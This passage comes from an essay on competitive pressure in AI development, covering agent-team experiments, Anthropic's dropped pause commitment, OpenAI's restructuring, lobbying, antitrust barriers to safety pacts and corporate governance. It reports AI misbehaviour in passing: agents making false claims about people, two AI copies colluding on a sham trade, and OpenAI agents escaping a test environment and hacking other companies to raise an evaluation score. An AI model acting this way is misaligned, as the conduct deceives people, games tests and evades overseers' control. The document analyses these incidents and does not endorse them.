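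Much of the failure came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5. In the group orders, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always received the special request, but in roughly a third to half of cases it placed the order before reading the request. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of previously failed runs, compared with 46 percent when they reran those cases without the block. These failures to coordinate differ from a prisoner's dilemma because the agents had little to gain from them.

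Agents made false statements here too. In the group orders, an AI judge found unsupported claims about someone in 58 percent of Opus 5's team runs and 53 percent of Sonnet 5's. Nobody had given these agents a performance target, so dishonesty alone doesn't prove that pressure has distorted an objective.

The contrast with *Moloch's Bargain* is clearest when an agent has no rival.

| | El and Zou | Paliskara and colleagues |
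|---|---|---|
| What the researchers changed | The model's weights, by training it to win an audience | Whether users shared an agent or had one each |
| An agent with no rival | Most trained models still mislead more than their untrained versions | An agent with the computing budget to itself does better than large teams |
| Effect of instructions | Telling models to be truthful didn't prevent the increase | Telling agents which code mattered most, and to drop the last item, brought teams to about 97% of the best result |

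An agreement helped the programmers' agents because each was still trying to do what its user wanted. The two copies of GPT-6 Astra in the coffee economy also made and kept an agreement, but they already had targets for revenue instead of profit, so cooperating made the sham trade possible.

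## AI developers under pressure from investors, governments and rivals

Researchers can't run an AI company both with and without rivals, as they can with a model, so the evidence about developers is what they promised, why they said they changed their promises, and what they did when a promise became hard to keep. An observer can still ask whether a company regrets its choice, whether it would sign a binding pact, and what it does once the pressure ends. But every company that retreats from a promise has a reason to blame its rivals, because that explanation faults nobody inside the company.

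### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as the company's models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. But Anthropic warned from the start that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

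In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), released in July, still gives the reason as "a collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others released systems without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace for everyone, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

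By the regret criterion, Anthropic is claiming that pausing alone would be a mistake even by its considered values. That claim could be wrong. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that slows down alone makes a catastrophe less likely, so a lab that cared only about the overall risk should slow down even if the others don't promise to. Anthropic's argument holds only if the benefits of keeping a careful company at the frontier, such as its safety research and its influence on policy, outweigh that reduction in risk, and nobody has measured those benefits.

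Anthropic also gave up the promise before it had to keep it. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed to introduce the safeguards required so far by itself and "at reasonable costs". It gave three reasons for expecting trouble later:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that they were safe but did not prove them dangerous. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
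- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so rules that would bind every developer were not coming soon.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

The trouble with tests would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. The difficulty of building a safeguard doesn't justify dropping the promise, since a company that can't build it can still pause. Pausing looks pointless only because there are rivals. So the collective-action problem is a real part of Anthropic's explanation, but the company had other reasons for wanting a more flexible policy.

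Anthropic replaced the old promise with several that depend on what its competitors do. The first two in the table cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or are likely to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
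| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

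Anthropic's second promise is to match careful rivals, as Jervis's state would match restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company cuts corners even when its rival is careful. If Anthropic means what it says, it feels little temptation to exploit careful rivals, and its problem is whether it can trust them to be careful. But the promise is untested, and Anthropic itself judges whether its competitors' measures are strong and whether its own are as good.

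The same policy also contains evidence of pressure inside the company. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it wants to act as a "forcing function" because the work involved "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A company doesn't need to force itself to do something it already gives the right weight, so Anthropic evidently expects commercial pressure to shift its staff's priorities away from safety. The old pause promise helped to prevent this. When Anthropic announced the change, it listed an internal forcing function first among the original policy's purposes and said the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards. It describes the new goals as "not hard commitments", so it may have weakened its protection against a distorted objective to deal with a collective-action problem.

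Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word by making the change, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to loosen their commitments further.

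OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. It allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. With such clauses in force at several companies, one careless release could allow all the others to relax their safeguards. A company that wants to cooperate would write such a clause to avoid being the only careful one, but a company that wants an excuse to relax would write one too. The two can be told apart by whether they also tighten their safeguards when their rivals do. Anthropic's clauses commit it to trying to do this, while OpenAI's only describes when it may relax.

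### What investors wanted

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. In December 2024 it proposed a more conventional company structure, saying that investors would provide as much capital as it needed only in return for ordinary shares. A planned $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

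A group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's plan to end its non-profit's control, because they believed the plan would remove the protections the non-profit existed to provide. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. Under the arrangement completed in October 2025, the non-profit owned about a quarter of the new company and appointed its board, but investors' returns were no longer capped.

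The limit had reduced what investors stood to gain from winning. In the contest between two rivals who divide their resources between winning and testing, the amount each puts into winning rises in proportion to the prize. Without the limit, shareholders have more reason to want OpenAI to race, although its directors can still put the mission first. Eleven months after the restructuring, OpenAI abandoned a model's release over safety concerns, which suggests that the directors sometimes do.

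OpenAI's explanation fits a collective-action problem if it needed the capital mainly to keep up with rivals who were spending as heavily. A pact to spend less would then have made the restructuring unnecessary. But OpenAI would still answer to investors with unlimited returns if it signed such a pact now, or even if every rival disappeared. To know whether its operative objective has changed too, an observer would need to see many decisions in which the mission and shareholders' interests conflicted, and private companies rarely publish those.

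Anthropic's spending commitments also put it under pressure to keep growing quickly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that before its share sale the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

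These commitments make it harder for Anthropic to slow down, without changing what anyone there values. A delay that a debt-free company could survive might ruin one with bills like these, much as Shleifer's factory owner could no longer afford to employ adults once his income had halved. But Anthropic took on the bills voluntarily. A company that expects to want to slow down has a reason to avoid such commitments, unless it thinks it can't stay at the frontier without them. If that is why Anthropic signed, the race caused the commitments, and Anthropic will remain under pressure from them to move fast even if the race eases. The total alone doesn't show how much of the spending Anthropic could postpone or cancel.

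### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers specifically accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, weakening its pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

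In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, describes the problem as a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and what it does. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the signatories, who agree on very little else, are all worried by a company that has talked itself into believing that "its own dominance is the greater good".

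Hendrycks is describing motivated reasoning. Anthropic's leaders could care about safety as much as ever and have persuaded themselves, because it was convenient, that the world is safer if they win. They could also have reached that conclusion honestly. Either way, they would develop AI quickly while warning loudly about its dangers.

Most of the signatories have no stake in Anthropic and evidently don't find the argument convincing, which is some evidence of motivated reasoning. But the list is not a fair sample, because the organisers sought people who agreed with them, and some of the signatories run other AI companies.

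Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's strategy in another essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called the strategy a "race to the top", meant to show that responsible practices are possible and to make rivals copy them. He denied that it means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but accepted that it works better for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He added that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

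In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks that even the industry's best practices fall far short of what is needed. If so, raising rivals to Anthropic's level by example isn't worth speeding everyone up. On this view, Anthropic could be mistaken about how much safety is enough even if competition hasn't distorted its objective.

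Anthropic has been accused of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. If investors do pay more for a safe company, their pressure partly favours safety. Dafoe's point about customers also applies to investors, because competitors will supply whatever safety helps them win. The safety most at risk is the part that investors can't see, and a good reputation is no evidence about that part.

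### The Pentagon, Google and military work

A government can be an AI developer's customer and regulator and also threaten it. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can lose a company defence business. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.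 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Here Anthropic kept to a value even as doing so required much greater sacrifice. The pressure may still have affected the company's objective, since a small weight on pressure can leave behaviour unchanged, but any distortion was too small to change this decision.

Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented much, because other suppliers were available. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. A company that cared only about whether autonomous weapons exist would have had little reason to give up so much by refusing. Anthropic's conduct looks more like that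 of the suppliers in Dewatripont and Tirole's model who consider an act wrong in itself. Anthropic may also have hoped to set a precedent, or judged that staff and other customers would reward its stand. The public record does not show which of these motives led it to refuse.

Anthropic gave up one promise and went to court over another in the same year, so it is hard to call the company simply principled or corrupted. A pressure weight applies to a particular value, and Anthropic's may be high for one value and close to zero for another. A collective-action explanation also predicts a difference between the two cases. Anthropic says that pausing alone might make the world less safe, whereas a company can always refuse by itself to do what it thinks is wrong.

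In 2018, after thousands of its employees objected to a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025 without any public fight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the new principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

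Google's explanation, which is neither of the two standard ones, describes a race between countries. Google did not say that it wanted every company to stay out of military work but that its rivals made this impossible. If democracies ought to lead in military AI, a pact among American companies to refuse such work would be harmful, so Google would presumably not have signed one. If this explanation is sincere, Hassabis and Manyika changed their minds for a reason relevant to the promise, and the new principles are part of the company's considered values.

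Helping democracies lead was also a convenient reason, because defence ministries had money to spend. Four companies reversed their positions in about two years, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could be either the argument or the money. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, whose institute publishes the index, said only "Boy oh boy has that changed" and did not suggest a motive. A better test of Google's motive would be whether it still turns down profitable military work that does nothing to help democracies lead.

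### Who leaves and who stays

Resignations could change an AI company's priorities even if its leaders' priorities stayed the same. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If the employees who worry most about safety are also the most likely to resign, a company's average concern for safety will fall even if no one becomes less concerned.

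One resignation can't show that this is happening. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. But he stayed at the company and said he believed it was trying its best. The two men seem to share the same values and fear, but disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

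Selection can change one company without changing the industry. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic. His move lowered the average concern for safety at one company and raised it at another. If Coxon stays out of the industry altogether, no other company will gain from his departure. To estimate the selection term in Price's equation, a researcher would need to know what employees believed before they left, where they went, and who replaced them.

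Amodei describes how competition for recruits can favour safety. Many recruits tell Anthropic that they chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Competition for talent leads to harmful bonuses in Bénabou and Tirole's model, but it can also improve conduct if talented people care about how a company behaves. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but considers the evidence weak in one respect, because applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices influenced their decision.

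Employees who own shares in an AI company lose money if a slowdown lowers its value, so their public calls for one carry some weight. But a company can also use shares to keep employees quiet. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the practice. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a web page about Anthropic's ethics, relays a critic's claim that Anthropic had also put such promises into severance agreements and backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. Such agreements make the record of resignations misleading, because the people with the strongest complaints may have been paid to keep quiet.

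### Would they sign a pact?

In 2026 the companies and their staff began openly asking for a pact. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, provided that several leading labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that Anthropic conceded a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

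On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to improve their score on an evaluation. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government, in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem in the same way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to write the petition and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with the White House.

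In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

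By the pact test, all this is evidence of a collective-action problem. People who had stopped caring about safety entirely would have no reason to want their rivals slowed down along with themselves. Specialists outside the companies also consider the race dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, and the experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent if nobody took new precautions. Their estimate was 10 percent or lower in a scenario with practical precautions, so they seem to think that policy can reduce the risk. These figures are opinions, and the experts did not say which of the two explanations they had in mind.

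One reason to discount the calls for a pact is that making them carried little risk, because nobody was likely to accept. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax. The think tank Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically impossible for both countries at present, since the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry and China won't accept inspections of confidential models.

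The companies also had something to gain from asking, as both were preparing to sell shares. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites experts and former government evaluators who think the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's work on geopolitics, said that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been asking for regulation for several years. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who later signed the statement against Anthropic, said he did not think the June proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

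A pact can favour whoever proposes it. A limit on the rate of progress preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capabilities lets the others catch up. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to pace it, and Amodei himself writes that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company's support for a pact is therefore better evidence of concern about safety when the pact would hurt its competitive position. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, so Altman's approval of it is better evidence of that concern than Amodei's.

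### Lobbying against the rules

Companies' actions on actual bills are more informative than their statements about hypothetical treaties. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory independent audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Yet in September, OpenAI's representatives told reporters that the labs needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate them.

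This conduct is puzzling if the problem is purely one of collective action. If OpenAI wants to test carefully and fears only that it will bear the expense alone, it should welcome a law that imposes the same expense on all its American rivals. At least three things could explain the opposition.

- OpenAI's objective could be distorted. Its leaders may value outside audits, while the staff who deal with legislators answer to someone who judges them by how few obligations they let through.
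- The company could simply prefer audits it controls, because a voluntary auditor is cheaper and easier to dismiss. Its values would then be undistorted and less demanding than its public statements.
- It could object honestly to these bills. A state law might require audits that no competent auditor can yet perform, or fifty states might each demand a different one, and a state law would not reach Chinese competitors.

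An honest objector can usually say what wording it would accept. If OpenAI offered legislators a different but equally strict audit requirement, the last explanation would become much more likely. If it opposed every version, the other two would become much more likely. Telling a distorted objective from plain self-interest is harder, because both lead to the same lobbying. It would help to know whether the people who signed the petition knew about the lobbying and what they thought of it.

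In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices and that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a competing bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than no federal law at all. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal government relations, answered that policymakers had asked to see the company's existing proposals in legal form, and that the draft did not include everything it hoped to see passed. He said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this answer unsatisfactory, arguing that a draft a company circulates shows what it would settle for.

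A month later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from being sued. The criticism may have changed his mind, or he and the policy staff may have wanted different things all along. If they did, Anthropic is another case where a diagnosis has to specify whose objective it describes.

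The rest of the evidence on lobbying is less specific. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million, but that total covers all digital businesses and all kinds of rules. It also notes that AI companies have commercial reasons to resist transparency rules and inspections. France and Germany also lobbied the European Union to soften its requirements for the most general AI models, because they feared for their own competitiveness.

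The most persuasive evidence of what a company values is a sacrifice it makes when its rivals don't. OpenAI paused part of its model development after its agents hacked other companies. Anthropic committed to Amodei's first step without waiting for anyone else, has since begun working with evaluators inside the company, and postponed training its latest model. No company would do any of these things in a strict prisoner's dilemma. But OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, and both companies were trying to impress investors and regulators, so each may have expected to gain more than it gave up.

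## Which remedies fit which cause

A remedy for a race to the bottom can fail because it addresses the wrong cause. In the care example, two actors each decide whether to take care, which costs 4 and is worth 5 to each of them. At a pressure weight λ of 0.5, both skip care but would sign a binding pact to take it, so brokering one solves the problem. At λ = 0.7, they would refuse the same pact, and more skilful negotiation would not change that.

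Lowering the pressure would help them more. Once λ drops below 0.6, a pact becomes possible, and below 0.2 each would take care without one. But this remedy can't help in an ordinary dilemma, where care is worth only 3 and λ is already zero.

A fine for skipping care can work in all these cases if it is large enough. At λ = 0.5 an actor sees taking care alone as a loss of 1.5, so the fine has to exceed 1.5. At λ = 0.7 it has to exceed 2.5.

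| Considered value of care | λ | Offer a pact | Remove the pressure | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Both take care | No pressure to remove | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | Both take care | Both take care | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | Both refuse | Both take care | 2.5 |

These amounts assume that the actor gives the fine its full weight. A manager whose bonus depends on launch dates may discount a fine as heavily as care, especially if the company pays it years later. The fine then has to exceed 3 at λ = 0.5 and about 8.3 at λ = 0.7. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, all these amounts double. A fine that is too small may do harm, as seems to have happened at the day-care centres in Haifa, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

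A fine of 3 would make every actor in the table take care, so a regulator could set it without knowing which row applies. But some actors have good reason to skip care. If care is worth only 1.5 to each of them, the fine leaves both worse off by 1. These actors behave exactly like those at λ = 0.7, so the regulator still needs to find out why actors skip care, unless the public gains enough from care to justify the fine anyway.

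### What makes a pact hold

Askell and colleagues say that five factors favour cooperation, of which one is trust and the other four are payoffs. At λ = 0.5, skipping care looks better by 1.5 whatever the other actor does, so trust makes no difference until the payoffs change.

Suppose each actor deposits 2 with a third party and loses the deposit if inspectors catch it skipping care while the other takes care. If inspectors catch every breach, taking care is the better choice for an actor who is more than 75 percent sure that the other will take care. If they catch 80 percent of breaches, that threshold rises to about 94 percent. If they catch fewer than 75 percent, skipping care is the better choice even for an actor who is certain that the other will take care.

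At λ = 0.7 neither actor would pay the deposit, because each sees joint care as a loss of 1. Trust and inspections wouldn't help here, because they only stop actors from cheating on an agreement they already want.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies build trust by opening up in small steps, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step. Companies could also work together on safety research, or reward careful developers with early access to new computing hardware. Repeated dealings also discourage cheating, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But if AI progress becomes very fast, a company that falls behind may never get a chance to retaliate.

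Two older industries show how much enforcement matters. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

AI companies already cooperate when they have to give up little. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to catch Chinese competitors copying their models. All three gain from this and none has to slow down, so it is weak evidence about whether they could keep a safety pact. A pact would also need wider membership than the Forum's. Just Security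 notes that the Forum includes no startups, and that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has not joined.

Verifying a slowdown would be harder than sharing information. Anthropic says each company would have to confirm that the others had stopped, and Scientific American points out that the scale of the computing infrastructure complicates monitoring. The companies would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

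### When a safety pact is illegal

American competition law may forbid the agreement needed to solve a collective-action problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause looks much like such an agreement.

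Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing obliges any of them to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend legally than a formal pact, though one developer's failed test still delays another's product. A formal pact carries the most legal risk, because the commitments and checks that would make it effective would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

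Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger public safety. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but Felstead thinks a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against taking that chance, since a losing defendant pays three times the damages.

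A recent lawsuit illustrates the threat. On 16 September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's policy chief as saying that the three companies had been talking for several weeks. Two days later, a plaintiff sued them and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. In a post about the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, Hetzscholdt (2026) considers the suit weakest on whether consumers have yet suffered measurable harm.

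AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

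Wanting both a rule and a pact is consistent with a collective-action problem, because each would restrain a company's rivals. But companies that only wanted higher prices would also like an antitrust exemption. When two firms pay sales bonuses, a pact to abolish them would raise the firms' profits, but customers would lose more than the firms gained. The case for an exemption therefore depends on limiting it to safety. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would cover only the sharing of information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

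Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance to an exemption. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought existing law was adequate, though many wanted the government to say in advance which arrangements it would accept. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over exemptions suggests. But Just Security notes that official opinions often take months. The government has also withdrawn its general guidelines from 2000 and, according to the Mercatus Center, began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

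### Shielding a company from pressure

If a company's objective is distorted, a more direct remedy is to protect the company from whoever is distorting it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term amoral drift for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bidder offers shareholders an extra $20 each because it plans to raise profits by polluting. One shareholder would give up $100 to prevent the pollution, but has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing is then worth one cent to that shareholder, who sells. Boards that fear such a bid start polluting before one is made, so the shareholders' collective-action problem distorts the company's objective.

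*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines the structures that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted to prevent this.

| Structure | Intended protection | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control | A board without shareholders oversees the business | The business still depends on its staff and suppliers |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance profit against a public purpose | Only large shareholders can sue, and courts rarely overrule directors |
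| Purpose trust with special voting shares | Trustees elect most of the directors | The company and its shareholders can sue the trustees, but the public can't |

OpenAI's non-profit board tested its power in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

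The chapter attributes this to what it calls superstakeholders, meaning staff and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and whom the company can't do without. OpenAI's staff had shares, and a sale completed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft was an investor and also supplied the computing power. Altman had once said OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without it. The board had no shareholders to fear, but it couldn't run a company without staff or computers. The chapter calls this account speculative. Many employees may simply have thought the board was wrong.

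Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that, according to the chapter in early 2025, would eventually elect three of five directors. That should stop a hostile bidder from taking over the board, which matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company. But the trust doesn't reduce the company's dependence on its staff and suppliers. Trustees serve one-year terms, and two of the first five had left without being replaced when the chapter appeared. Research on firms owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, suggests that they do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. According to the chapter, trustees with one-year terms probably won't think of themselves that way.

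Protection from investors can also give too much freedom to whoever replaces them. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, say that only Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, had previously let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule investors. They argue that the company's guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the mission. A single company is thin evidence, but the objection is sound in principle because guardians can have distorted objectives too.

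Changing how companies pay people would deal with superstakeholders more directly. The chapter proposes giving staff more shares if the company meets its safety goals over three years. But executives whose pay depends on social and environmental targets nearly always meet them, which suggests the targets are too easy. Three years is also too short for dangers that may take decades to appear. Another idea is a loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission, which would dilute the holdings of the investors who pushed them to abandon it. The company could then pay its staff in cash, but it would have to find lenders willing to accept low returns.

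Such protection makes most sense for companies that already want to behave well. Dewatripont and Tirole recommend shielding non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers from intense competition instead of weakening competition policy for everyone. Suppose a supplier would need to offer a $3 discount to keep customers who dislike its ethical choices, but competition has left it a margin of only $2. A subsidy of $1 per customer would let it offer the discount without losing money.

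Subsidising a developer in a race can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the subsidy and who receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide computing power between safety and performance. Making computing cheaper for a developer who is much more worried than its rivals about how hard safety is to achieve typically makes a disaster less likely. The same subsidy for a developer who is only slightly more worried often makes a disaster more likely, because the developer may spend too much of the extra computing power on performance. A very large subsidy to any single developer avoids this problem by putting that developer far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. These results come from a model, not data, and to target a smaller subsidy a government would have to know how worried each developer was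 relative to its rivals.

Moral appeals are easier to make, but Shleifer doubts that they work on competitors with no profit to spare, even when the appeals convince managers, boards and shareholders alike. They are more useful when people have stopped caring or have persuaded themselves that a test is useless.

### Safety that competition rewards

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has made AI safer, because the pressure to release new models also gives companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to provoke deception, flattery, sabotage and other misconduct in a model, and has another model score the results. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with significant progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

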